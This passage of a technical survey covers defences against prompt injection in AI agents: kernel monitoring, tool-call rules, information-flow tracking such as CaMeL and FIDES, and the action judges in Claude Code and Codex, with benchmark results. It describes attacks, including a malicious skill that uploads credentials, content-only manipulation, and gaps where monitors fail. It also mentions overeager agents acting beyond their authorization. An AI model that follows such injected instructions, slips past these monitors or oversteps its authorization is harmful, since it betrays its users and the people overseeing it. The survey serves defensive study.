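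With the invoice skill, the agent could read the credentials, but Argus would pause the upload because the user did not name the server. The auditor would have to recognise that formatting an invoice does not require sending credentials. For the deployment task, Argus would approve the upload without an audit if the user had named the destination. If the user had only written "publish the website", the auditor would have to infer that the upload was legitimate.

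#### Test results

Kashyap and colleagues built ORBIT, a benchmark of 126 attack scenarios and 43 harmless ones in which an agent runs real shell commands. Each successful attack leaves a specific trace, such as a marker file, so the score does not depend on Argus's own alerts. The researchers ran every scenario five times and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once.

The attack rates below cover 111 scenarios and exclude 15 others in which the attacker tried but failed to disable the monitor. The last two columns give the share of user tasks that the agent completed despite the attacks.

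| Agent's model | Attack success without Argus | Attack success with Argus | Harmless scenarios flagged | Tasks completed without Argus | Tasks completed with Argus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 44.1% | 0 of 43 | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 2 of 43 | 100% | 98.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0% | 0 of 43 | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 12 of 43 | 98.4% | 97.6% |

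The paper gives an attack success rate of 38.9% for GPT-5.1 with Argus, but unlike the other figures, this one includes the 15 extra scenarios. Without them, 49 of 111 attacks (44.1%) succeeded.

Argus reduced attack success with every model and barely affected the agents' ability to finish their tasks. But even without Argus, Opus 4.7 resisted more attacks than any of the other three models did with it. Argus raised no false alarms with GPT-5.1 but flagged 28% of the harmless scenarios with GLM-5.2. The auditor and the tasks were the same, so the rate of false alarms depends partly on how an agent works.

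#### Does Argus answer Errico's objection?

Argus partly overcomes the limitation Errico describes. It obtains the user's request without changing the agent's code, and its auditor can check whether an action fits that request. But the auditor does this with a language model outside the kernel, so Argus is an example of the combination Errico recommends. The auditor resembles an action judge that examines system calls instead of tool calls.

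The results with GPT-5.1 also suggest that judging intent remains difficult. In the three groups of scenarios involving attacker commands, credential theft and leaks from build logs, Argus cut successful attacks from 45 of 45 to 4 of 45. In the three groups with instructions planted in files, search results and web pages, 28 of 45 attacks still succeeded. Kashyap and colleagues explain that the system calls in these attacks also occur in ordinary work, so the auditor has to judge the intent behind them. The totals combine all the checks, so they do not show how much the auditor contributed.

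Another 15 attacks put the malicious instruction in the user's own request, and 14 succeeded. Argus is not designed for this case because it treats the user's words as the source of authority.

#### Running cost

Argus took an average of 21.2 milliseconds to attach to an agent, which it does once per session. Kashyap and colleagues conclude that the overhead is too small to notice, but the attachment time does not include the main sources of overhead. They did not report how long Argus pauses actions, how often it calls the auditor or what those calls cost. A paused upload may have to wait for a language model's answer, which usually takes far longer than 21 milliseconds.

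### Actions through remote services

A local monitor records much less when another company's computers carry out the action. Suppose the invoice skill tells the agent to forward each invoice through an online email service. The service stores the login, so the agent does not open a credentials file. The local log contains only an encrypted connection to a server that the agent also contacts for every legitimate email.

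A monitor that copies text before encryption might still capture the request to forward the invoice. This works only if the agent uses an encryption library that the monitor can hook into. Some programs, including many written in Go or Rust, have encryption built in, so Argus cannot read their traffic this way.

Browser agents pose a similar problem because, at the kernel level, clicking a button to send a message or make a payment appears only as more traffic between the browser and a website that is already open. Kashyap and colleagues acknowledge that system calls alone do not reveal such actions. Argus also runs only on Linux and cannot link the actions of agents that run as separate process trees.

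Some agents, such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, run on the vendor's computers, where the customer cannot install a monitor. For these, Errico proposes that the vendor pause before each action and send the tool's name, the action's details and the user's identity to a policy service that the customer controls. The action would go ahead only if the service approved it. The customer would have to trust the vendor to submit every action.

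## Checking each tool call before it is carried out

Software can also check an agent's action earlier, after the model proposes a tool call but before the tool runs. The proposed call contains some details that a system log lacks. For example, when the agent forwards an invoice through an online email service, the call includes the recipient, message and attachment in readable form.

### Between the proposal and the execution

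A model requests a tool call by writing text that names the tool and gives the arguments, and the software around the model either runs the call or refuses it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence in which this software checks every proposed call against a policy, a rule that returns yes or no, and runs the tool only after a yes. After a no, the software reports the refusal to the model in place of the tool's result, so the agent can look for another way to finish the task.

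In the invoice example, the proposed call is a web request. Its destination comes from SKILL.md, the invoice comes from the developer's folder, and the agent read the credentials from a file in an earlier call. The check can use all of this, along with the developer's original request, because the software that runs it also holds the conversation. But if the call starts a script, the call contains only the command, not the script's actions.

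### Fixed rules on tools and arguments

The simplest check compares the call with a list of rules. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes three kinds of rule. A deny rule blocks a call, an ask rule pauses it until the user approves, and an allow rule lets it run without a prompt. Claude Code checks them in that order and applies the first match, even if a later rule is more specific. For example, if a developer denies all commands for Amazon's cloud service, an allow rule for one harmless listing command has no effect.

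A rule can cover a whole tool or only calls with certain arguments. When a deny rule covers a whole tool, Claude Code removes the tool from the model's context. The software enforces these rules, so they apply regardless of what the model has read. By contrast, an instruction in the project's notes that forbids uploads only influences what the model tries to do, and a malicious skill may counteract that influence.

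A list of approved addresses would stop the invoice skill's upload, but it would also stop the deployment skill's upload until the developer added the cloud provider's address. An ask rule would leave the decision to the developer, who would have to notice that the address in the approval prompt has nothing to do with formatting invoices. A rule against reading the credentials file would stop both skills.

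Rules about arguments work best when the tool has separate fields, such as an email tool with a field for the recipient. They are much weaker for shell commands because the same action can be written in many ways, and signature scanners have the same weakness with prose. Anthropic calls patterns that try to constrain a command's arguments "fragile", and warns that a deny rule covers the form Claude usually writes but is not a security boundary around the program. For limits that must hold however a command is written, it recommends a sandbox that restricts file and network access directly.

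### How labels combine

A fixed rule treats an address the same way whether the user typed it or a stranger's web page supplied it. Information-flow tracking distinguishes the two cases by attaching labels to data. Costa and colleagues use one label to mark the data's origin as trusted or untrusted and another, for secrecy, to list who may read the data.

When an agent mixes data, the result takes the stricter label of each kind:

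- It is untrusted if any ingredient is untrusted.
- Only people who may read every ingredient may read the result.

If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text based on both:

{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

Paraphrasing data does not remove its labels. According to *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), a summary of two records can be released only with authorisation for both.

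The data in the invoice example might have these labels:

| Data | Origin | Who may receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| Invoice | Trusted | Developer, client |
| Cloud credentials | Trusted | Developer, cloud provider |
| Invoice with credentials attached | Trusted | Developer |
| Text of a public web page | Untrusted | Anyone |

Nobody can reliably determine which parts of a model's context influenced its answer, so the software gives each answer the combined label of the whole context. After the agent reads one untrusted web page, every tool call it proposes is also labelled untrusted.

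Costa and colleagues define two basic policies on these labels:

- Trusted action: a call with real consequences may go ahead only if it depends entirely on trusted data.
- Permitted flow: data may go only to recipients who are allowed to read it.

Suppose a web page, rather than a skill, tells the agent to send the credentials to an outside server. The first policy blocks the call because untrusted text was in the context when the model chose the destination. The second blocks it because the server is not on the credentials' list of permitted readers. Neither policy depends on the page's wording, so rephrasing the instruction does not change the result. On its own, the second policy limits the damage from prompt injection but does not prevent it, since an attacker can still influence what the agent sends to permitted recipients.

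### CaMeL and FIDES

These policies would make a simple agent nearly useless, because after reading one email it could no longer send any. Two systems published in 2025 address this problem: CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, and FIDES, by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft. Both build on a pattern that Simon Willison proposed in 2023, in which a planning model proposes tool calls without reading untrusted data, and a separate quarantined model with no tools reads that data.

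Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how CaMeL works:

1. The planning model receives the user's request and writes a complete program for the task in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program and stores the tools' results in variables. The planning model does not read them.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter asks the quarantined model and stores its answer in another variable.
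4. Every value carries a record of its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, a policy examines the tool, the arguments and these records, and allows or denies the call.

For example, a user may ask the agent to find Bob's address in a chat channel and send him a message. A malicious instruction in the channel cannot add a step to the program, because the program was complete before any model read the channel. The instruction might still make the quarantined model return the wrong address. But the system records that the address came from untrusted text, so a policy can stop the agent from sending anything confidential there.

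In FIDES, the model plans one step at a time, as in the usual agent loop. FIDES stores a tool result in a variable only if adding the result to the context would make the context's label stricter. The planning model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, which is enough for a request such as "send my last three emails to Alice".

If the plan depends on what the emails say, the model can open the variable, but doing so makes its context untrusted and restricts later actions. It can also ask the quarantined model a narrow question, such as whether any email asks for a meeting. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, too little to hold an instruction, so a policy may let the agent act on it.

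Planning everything in advance also uses fewer tokens than planning at every step. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen and found that a CaMeL-style design added 1.88 times the undefended agent's tokens. A FIDES-style design added 29.6 times as many as the undefended agent used, because it sent the full history to the planning model at every step.

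### Is a skill trusted or untrusted?

CaMeL and FIDES protect against malicious text in the data that tools return. They treat the user, the system prompt and the tool descriptions as trustworthy. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), which extends FIDES, explicitly excludes attacks through tool descriptions. A skill is hard to classify this way because the user chose to install it, but a stranger may have written it.

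The result for the invoice skill depends on how the operator labels SKILL.md and combines the two policies. Costa and colleagues discuss requiring a call that sends data out to satisfy both policies. Kolluri and colleagues allow such a call if it satisfies either one, so that a user can deliberately share confidential information. The table applies these rules to the two skills, assuming that the cloud provider is on the credentials' list of readers and the invoice skill's server is not.

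| Label on SKILL.md | Policies required | Invoice skill's upload | Deployment skill's upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Both | Refused | Allowed |
| Trusted | Either | Allowed | Allowed |
| Untrusted | Both | Refused | Refused |
| Untrusted | Either | Refused | Allowed |

Two of the four combinations separate the skills correctly, both by using the list of readers. Someone has to state in advance who may receive the credentials, because the tracking system does not determine that formatting an invoice requires none.

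The last combination would also prevent an agent with an untrusted skill in its context from taking other consequential actions, such as deleting files, without approval. CaMeL's planning model could not follow an untrusted skill at all, because it does not read untrusted text.

### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, which span four simulated settings. The table gives the percentage of tasks that agents based on GPT-4o completed without an attack. The last column is the unweighted average of the four settings.

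| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Ordinary agent, with policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| FIDES, no policies | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 60.6 |
| FIDES, with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

Without policies, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With policies, none succeeded against either. These counts exclude attacks that the benchmark scored as successful but that Costa and colleagues checked by hand and did not consider real violations.

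Full protection with FIDES therefore lowered performance by about 34 percentage points. About 24 of these were lost because FIDES hides data in variables, which GPT-4o often handled badly, and about 11 because calls were refused. A better model reduces the loss from hiding data. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES outperformed the ordinary agent by 16 points on average, compared with 8 with GPT-4o. The loss from refused calls is harder to remove, because several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids.

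Accounts of CaMeL's cost differ. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its task performance as comparable to that of an undefended agent. Two later reruns found a much higher cost:

- *SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version of CaMeL on all of AgentDojo. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks. Progent, which checks calls against rules, completed 59 but let at least 20 attacks through.
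- Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on the banking tasks with two models. With policies on, it completed 18 of 48 runs (37.5%) with each model, about half its level with policies off.

The reruns used different models and adaptations of the code, so neither gives a definitive figure for CaMeL. Garby and colleagues also found that most of CaMeL's protection does not depend on its policies. With policies off, it still resisted the attack in 138 of 141 runs with one model, even though a program for the user's task could have carried out these attacks. With policies on, it blocked every attack in the completed runs, so the lost tasks were a tradeoff for stopping the few remaining attacks.

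Kolluri and colleagues object that such comparisons count a task as failed when a policy refuses a protected agent's call, but ignore the approvals that a careful user would have to give an ordinary agent. They therefore counted the tasks that an agent could finish without asking a human anything. With o3-mini, an ordinary agent that needs approval for every consequential action finished 24.3% of tasks. Adding labels raised this to 35.5%, and FIDES reached 50.1%. By this measure, information-flow tracking makes an agent more useful, but the advantage shrinks if the baseline agent already gets most of its approvals from an action judge.

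### Work since 2025

Much of the later research tries to recover the lost tasks. Kolluri and colleagues' own system, Prudentia, gives the planning model the labels and policies that apply, so the model can avoid calls that would fail. Prudentia finished 59.1% of the tasks in the same test without help. The model can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data, which changes its label to trusted. If an email contains a to-do list of ten items, the user endorses the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed an average of 19.2 approvals across the benchmark, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

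Garby and colleagues also use endorsement, in an agent called Randori. They found gaps in CaMeL's tracking through which secrets could leak, and built a small programming language in which every operation carries labels forward. They have a computer-checked proof that programs in this language respect the labels, apart from explicit endorsements. Randori completed roughly twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL with policies on, and attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 attacked runs.

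Both successful attacks came from a task in which the user told the agent to make whatever payment a file specified. Garby and colleagues regard such tasks as a limit of information-flow tracking in general, because the user has asked the agent to obey the untrusted text. They also found that 97 of the 144 pairs of task and attack required a tool call that a program for the user's task would never contain. Planning before reading the untrusted text usually stops those attacks, so a system can score well overall even if its labels contribute little.

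A different complaint about CaMeL is that it refuses a call only when the program reaches it, possibly after hours of work. Nikolaou and colleagues check the whole program before any tool runs. Their system, CaMeLoT, converts the program into a map of its possible paths and tests each path against rules such as this one:

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every point on every path", and a tainted value is one that untrusted data influenced, so the rule forbids any payment whose recipient or amount came from untrusted text. If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT sends that path to the planning model, which can repair the program. The map simplifies loops, so CaMeLoT may reject some safe programs.

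Labels can get lost when one agent gives work to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) showed that a group of agents can be vulnerable even if CaMeL protects each one. The paper's remedy sends instructions and untrusted data through separate channels and passes the labels along with the data. In its benchmark, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately and 0.0% with the new channels. The change reduced the number of completed tasks, but only modestly for the strongest models.

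Passing labels along has its own drawback, known as label creep. Labels only become stricter as data moves, so more of the system ends up handling "secret" data that it isn't allowed to send anywhere. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this for groups of agents, without using a language model. In tasks with 20 tool calls, four of which involved secrets, the share of calls treated as secret was about 5 percentage points higher when five agents communicated through a central coordinator than when agents communicated directly.

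Spreading the work over more agents helped, but it also created more channels to monitor. Five fully connected agents have 10 channels, and twenty have 190. Giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents helped too. No arrangement removed the problem, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a safe way to relax labels.

### The action judge in Claude Code

An action judge compares the proposed call with what the user asked for, so it needs no labels or list of readers. Claude Code's auto mode uses one in place of most approval prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the design. Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026.

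#### The route of a tool call

Many calls never reach the judge. The user's deny and ask rules apply first. Claude Code then exempts tools that cannot change anything, such as those that read or search files, as well as calls that match the user's own narrow allow rules. It suspends broad allow rules, such as one for every shell command, because they would let the most dangerous calls bypass the judge. It also exempts file edits inside the project folder, since the user can review and undo them through version control.

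The judge examines the rest, including most shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and file changes elsewhere on the machine. It works in two stages:

1. A fast first stage answers with a single token, to block or to allow. Its instructions tell it to err on the side of blocking. If it allows the call, the call runs.
2. If the first stage flags the call, the same model receives the same prompt with a different final instruction, which asks it to reason step by step. This second verdict is final.

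The second stage uses compute-intensive reasoning to decide whether to release the small share of calls that the first stage flags. It can reuse most of the first stage's computation because the two prompts are nearly identical. Because it reviews only flagged calls, it cannot catch one that the first stage missed.

The prompt tells the judge to assess what an action would really do, including the contents of any script the agent writes and then runs. The judge must also treat everything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised unless the user's words cover it. In an example from Anthropic's configuration guide, "clean up the repo" does not authorise overwriting a project's shared history, but a direct request to overwrite it does.

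Such a direct request can override most of the blocking rules, but not the rule against sending private data to outsiders. By default, the judge treats only the working folder and the project's own remote repositories as trusted. Users can add other services in their settings, but the judge ignores any such settings in the project folder, so a downloaded project cannot add trusted services of its own.

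#### Why the judge does not receive tool outputs

The judge receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's standing instructions. Claude Code removes the results of earlier tool calls from this input because they are the main route for malicious instructions, which could mislead the judge. It also removes the agent's own messages, in which the agent might argue persuasively that a dangerous action was safe.

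For the invoice skill, the judge would receive a request to format invoices and a proposed upload of cloud credentials to an outside server. It can find that the request does not cover the upload without the skill's explanation about a "format check". Anthropic gives almost the same example, in which a file tells the agent to post secret settings to a web address "for validation".

With the deployment skill, the judge would receive a request to publish the website and an upload to the cloud provider. Auto mode allows standard uses of credentials but blocks releases to live systems unless the user clearly asked for them. If the developer has not listed the cloud provider or described the release specifically enough, the judge may block a legitimate upload.

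Without tool outputs, the judge cannot trace where the values in a tool call came from, which is the strength of information-flow tracking. If the agent proposes to cancel a job by its number, for example, the judge cannot tell whether the number came from a database query or the model made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for resistance to injection. In its tests, including the agent's messages and the tool outputs also made the judge worse at catching unauthorised actions. When the user's messages were removed as well, the judge missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that the user had plainly requested.

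Tool outputs still reach the agent itself, so auto mode also checks them with a live text classifier, which adds a warning to suspicious text.

When one agent delegates work to another, this causes a problem similar to the one Peters-Gill and colleagues found. The second agent receives the first agent's instruction in place of a user's message, so the instruction looks fully authorised. The judge therefore checks the task before the first agent hands it over, and reviews the second agent's actions before the results return to the first.

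When Claude Code blocks a tool call, it tells the agent to find a safer approach and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it asks the user to decide. A false alarm therefore usually adds one extra attempt without ending the task.

#### Published error rates

Anthropic tested the judge on three sets of actions. The false-positive rate comes from ordinary tool calls by its own employees.

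| Test set | Measure | After stage one | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send out data | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cut the false alarms from about 850 to about 40, but it also let through 39 of the synthetic attempts that the first stage had caught.

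The 17% is the share of overeager actions that the judge missed. In these, the agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user authorised, for example by using a login key it happened to find. They involve no attacker or prompt injection, so the figure doesn't measure how often the judge misses malicious instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. Users would rarely have said anything that could be mistaken for permission to send an invoice's data to a stranger. With 52 cases, the true rate for overeager actions could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

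The attempts behind the 5.7% figure are closer to the invoice example, since they included web requests with sensitive data and web addresses containing credentials. But Anthropic generated them for the test, so they are not a sample of real attacks.

These figures are from when the judge ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic has since given it more information, such as whether a repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

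### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released a similar feature for Codex in April 2026. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, explain that Codex normally works inside a sandbox that limits where it can write and whether it can use the network. Only calls that need to go beyond these limits are sent to the reviewer, a separate agent. In an illustration based on OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

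The two judges receive different information, according to the documentation in OpenAI's *Auto-review*:

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Calls it examines | All except exempt ones | Those that need approval to cross the sandbox boundary |
| User's messages | Yes | Yes |
| Agent's visible messages | No | Yes |
| Tool outputs | No | Relevant ones |
| Limit on refusals | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |

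OpenAI's reviewer can check whether a job number really came from a query, and it can make read-only checks, but this also means that text from an attacker may reach it. If the developer has allowed network access in the sandbox, the invoice skill's upload may not cross the sandbox's boundary, in which case the reviewer would not examine it.

Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer refused 99.3% of synthetic prompt-injection cases that involved running remote code, stealing secrets or uploading data. It refused 90.2% when the set also included destructive deletions and data tampering, although the researchers considered many of the additional misses too minor to block. The reviewer also refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. It approved 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox, so it wrongly refused at most 0.9% of them.

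Each company used its own test cases and its own definition of a dangerous action, so these results cannot be used to decide which company's judge is better. Trębacz and colleagues also report that testers found cases where Auto-review could be misled, and they say it should not be considered a guarantee of security.

### The Trajectory Labs test

One test ran the same attacks on both products. Anthropic commissioned it from Trajectory Labs and published the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Trajectory Labs used the versions of Claude Code and Codex current on 17 July 2026. It prepared 72 prompt-injection scenarios, which Anthropic did not have access to, and ran each ten times. A successful attack would have caused serious harm outside the test, such as financial fraud or the theft of sensitive data.

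| Model | Attacks that succeeded with the judge | Attacks that succeeded without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 19.03% |

None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review, 42 of 720 (5.83%) succeeded.

The last column shows that the Claude models resisted almost every attack without auto mode, so the test provides very little evidence of how much the judge adds. If the average covers the same three models, auto mode reduced the successes from about two in 2,160 attempts to none. Auto-review had far more successful attacks to prevent, and cut them from 137 to 42, a reduction of about 69%. The test is therefore good evidence that Claude Code was harder to hijack than Codex in these scenarios, but not that it has the better judge.

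The comparison has other limits. The ten attempts at each scenario are not independent, so the number of scenarios matters more than the number of attempts. With no successes in 72 scenarios, the share of similar scenarios in which an attack would work could still be about 4%. Trajectory Labs connected both products to a browser through its own software, so the test left out the safeguards in each company's browser extension. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. The choice of attacks does not obviously favour Anthropic, since their makers had refined them against an older Claude model, Opus 4.7.

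Auto mode can still miss attacks, although none succeeded in this test. Even after Anthropic strengthened the judge, it missed 7% of a separate set of synthetic attacks from the safety company Apollo Research.

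## What monitoring of actions misses or sees too late

Better models could correct many of the mistakes that action judges make today, but some harm is not visible in any single action, and some becomes visible only when it is too late to stop.

### Harm without an unusual action

A monitor that checks which tools an agent uses, and in what order, misses attacks that change only what the agent writes. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) calls this content-only manipulation. For example, a supplier could plant an instruction in an invoice that makes the agent's summary give the total as $50 instead of $500. The user asked for a summary and the agent wrote one, so the monitor finds nothing wrong. It would also miss a product recommendation that unfairly favours one seller. System logs don't help either. The prose attacks in MalSkillBench left no system-call trace.

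In *Grading the Graders*, Yin (2026) tested a detector that learned what a model's normal replies to a set of test prompts look like and flagged replies that differed statistically. When the model carried out an injected instruction but left no trace in its output, the detector caught 60% of cases, whichever text features it used. Even the better versions had a false-positive rate of about 30%, so an alert was weak evidence of an attack.

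This small study, published in August 2026, covered one model family, and its detector read replies, not actions. The 60% result is therefore not an estimate for action monitors, which miss different things. They can catch a secret upload that the reply does not mention, but not a false figure in the reply.

A tool call that the task requires can also be harmful. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran et al., 2026) describes an agent that settles a dispute over a damaged item. The shop's order record allows a refund of $899.99, but the buyer's evidence falsely gives the amount as $1,074.99. If the agent accepts that figure, it makes the expected refund call with the wrong amount.

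Zhang and colleagues built 90 cases of this kind in three simulated workplaces and tested several defences with five models. The table gives averages across the models.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| Progent (rules on tools and arguments) | 15.4% | 74.9% |
| DRIFT's text filter | 6.6% | 98.0% |
| CaMeL | 1.3% | 13.3% |

In the runs the researchers examined in detail, agents based on two of the models issued 116 harmful calls, and Progent's rules blocked only 8. The text filter, which removes suspected injections before the agent reads them, did much better, so reading the text is sometimes more useful than checking the action. CaMeL stopped nearly every attack, but agents using it complete so few tasks that they may often fail before they reach the harmful call.

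Zhang and colleagues propose checking whether each important argument comes from a source authorized to set it. For instance, the order record, but not the buyer, may determine the refund. A similar check could compare the total in a summary with the total on the invoice. A slanted recommendation is harder to catch because there is often no record of the correct answer.

### Schneider's limit on monitors

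Some rules are beyond a whole class of monitors, however good their judgement. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), considered monitors that observe one run up to the present and can only stop it. They have no information about the run's later steps or about what the program would have done with different data. Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule is a safety property, which means that it meets three conditions:

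- Each run obeys or breaks the rule by itself, regardless of other runs.
- Once a run has broken the rule, no later step can repair it.
- Every run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps.

A malicious instruction to leave part of a task undone can cause harm that a monitor cannot prevent if it can only stop the agent. The rule "Never contact an address outside this list" is a safety property because the first forbidden connection violates it permanently. The rule "Every paying customer eventually gets a receipt" has no such moment of violation, since a missing receipt could still be sent later. A deadline would create one, but the monitor still could not make the agent send the receipt.

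Secrecy can fail the first condition. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, show this with an agent that schedules meetings. The user lets it tell others which slots are free, but not why the other slots are busy. Compare two runs:

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Free slots | 10 and 11 | 10 and 11 |
| Why another slot is busy | Ordinary meeting | Confidential interview |
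| Slot that the agent offers | 10 | 11 |

Each offer is truthful and within the user's permission. But if the agent offers slot 11 because of the interview, someone who knows this pattern can infer the secret from the offer. Secrecy requires that, for any two runs t and t′:

if request(t) = request(t′) and free slots(t) = free slots(t′), then offer(t) = offer(t′)

Runs A and B together break this rule, but no single run can, because the rule compares offers across runs. A monitor that examines one run at a time therefore cannot detect a violation, and any alarm it raises could be false. Information-flow labels do not solve the problem either. The agent never copies the secret into its message, so the labels would have to block every offer it makes after reading the reason.

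Pandey and colleagues gave nine language models the steps of such runs one at a time. Eight never blocked a step in 30 tests each. The ninth blocked a step in three tests, but it also blocked one in a harmless comparison. When the models received both runs together, eight flagged the leak in all 30 tests and one flagged it in 17.

These runs came from a program that constructs violations, so they do not measure how often agents leak secrets this way. The researchers found no leak in 80 scheduling runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their first analysis reported one, but that result was an error caused by a word count in their own software. The agent had offered the same slots whatever the hidden reason was.

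There are three ways around the limit, each with a cost:

- **A stricter rule.** A monitor can forbid the agent to send anything after it reads a file, which is a safety property. This prevents the leak but also blocks harmless messages. ClawLess has a rule of this kind.
- **A comparison of runs.** A tester can repeat the task with a different secret and compare the results. Because an agent's choices also vary by chance, this takes many runs and gives only statistical evidence.
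- **Less information.** The agent can write its offer from a list of free slots alone, without ever receiving the reasons. This removes the leak at its source, but someone has to know in advance what the task requires.

### When an agent commits to following an injection

A monitor can also fail because it runs too early. A live text classifier examines a web page when it arrives, but the agent may write hundreds of words of reasoning before it acts. Jia, Liu and colleagues measured how much of the outcome is already fixed when the agent reads the injection (*The Window Is in the Reasoning*, October 2026).

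They used AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated office and banking tasks from earlier sections. The experiment had three steps:

1. Replay a recorded task up to the point where the agent first receives the injected text, with exactly the same context and the same simulated accounts.
2. Let the agent continue from that point several times, usually eight times without reasoning and four times with it.
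3. Record in which continuations the agent follows the injection.

If the text alone determines the outcome, all continuations from the same point should end the same way. The researchers calculated the share of the variation that lies between starting points:

V = Var[p(s)] / (y(1 − y))

Here p(s) is the probability that the agent follows the injection from starting point s, and y is the overall probability. Suppose the agent follows the injection in half of all runs. If it always does so from half of the starting points and never from the others, V is 1. If it does so half the time from every starting point, V is 0, and the outcome depends entirely on what happens after the agent reads the text.

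The table gives V for Qwen3-8B, a small open model whose reasoning can be turned on or off.

| Setting | V without reasoning | V with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Slack | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Workspace | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Travel | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| All four | 0.91 | 0.62 |

The situation at the moment of reading accounts for 91% of the variation in outcomes without reasoning but only 62% with reasoning. With reasoning, therefore, even a perfect monitor at that point could not predict many of the outcomes.

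To find out when the rest becomes fixed, Jia and colleagues cut the reasoning off at different points and let the agent continue four times from each cut. In the banking tasks, the fixed share rose from 66% at the time of reading to 78% after 30% of the reasoning, 84% after half and 87% after 70%. The reasoning therefore influences the decision and doesn't just explain a choice already made.

The balance differs between models. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, V was only 0.52 even without reasoning. Reasoning also reduced the share of runs in which Qwen3-8B followed injections from 42% to 32%, but increased Gemini's from 62% to 80%. Developers would have to measure their own agent before choosing where to put a monitor.

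#### Where to put the monitor

The researchers compared monitors at several points. Each monitor's score is the probability that, given two runs from the same starting point, it ranks the run in which the agent follows the injection above the run in which the agent does not. A monitor that reads only the incoming text scores exactly 0.5, because the text is the same in both runs.

After 30% of the reasoning in the banking tasks, the best possible score was about 0.78. GPT-4o, reading only that part, scored 0.50, no better than chance, and three stronger models scored between 0.67 and 0.74. In one later case, the agent carried out the injected request without mentioning it in its reasoning, and every monitor that read the reasoning missed it.

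Another method samples four continuations and has a model judge the tool calls in them. With GPT-5 as the judge, its score was within 0.04 of the best possible throughout. But each check takes four extra agent runs and four judgements, and following a continuation over several turns requires a safe copy of the environment.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were most accurate when they judged the calls that the agent actually issued, scoring 0.97 to 1.00. Jia and colleagues object that a check at this point leaves no time to intervene. This is a serious problem for a monitor that only sends alerts, but an action judge that holds the call until it reaches a verdict can still prevent the harm. For a reasoning agent, the tool call is therefore a good place for the main check, and earlier monitors can add warning time.

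All the results come from one benchmark and mostly from small models, so the exact shares may not apply to current commercial agents. With reasoning on, two runs of the same task disagreed in up to 35% of cases, which is another reason to repeat sandbox tests.

### Harm spread over harmless steps

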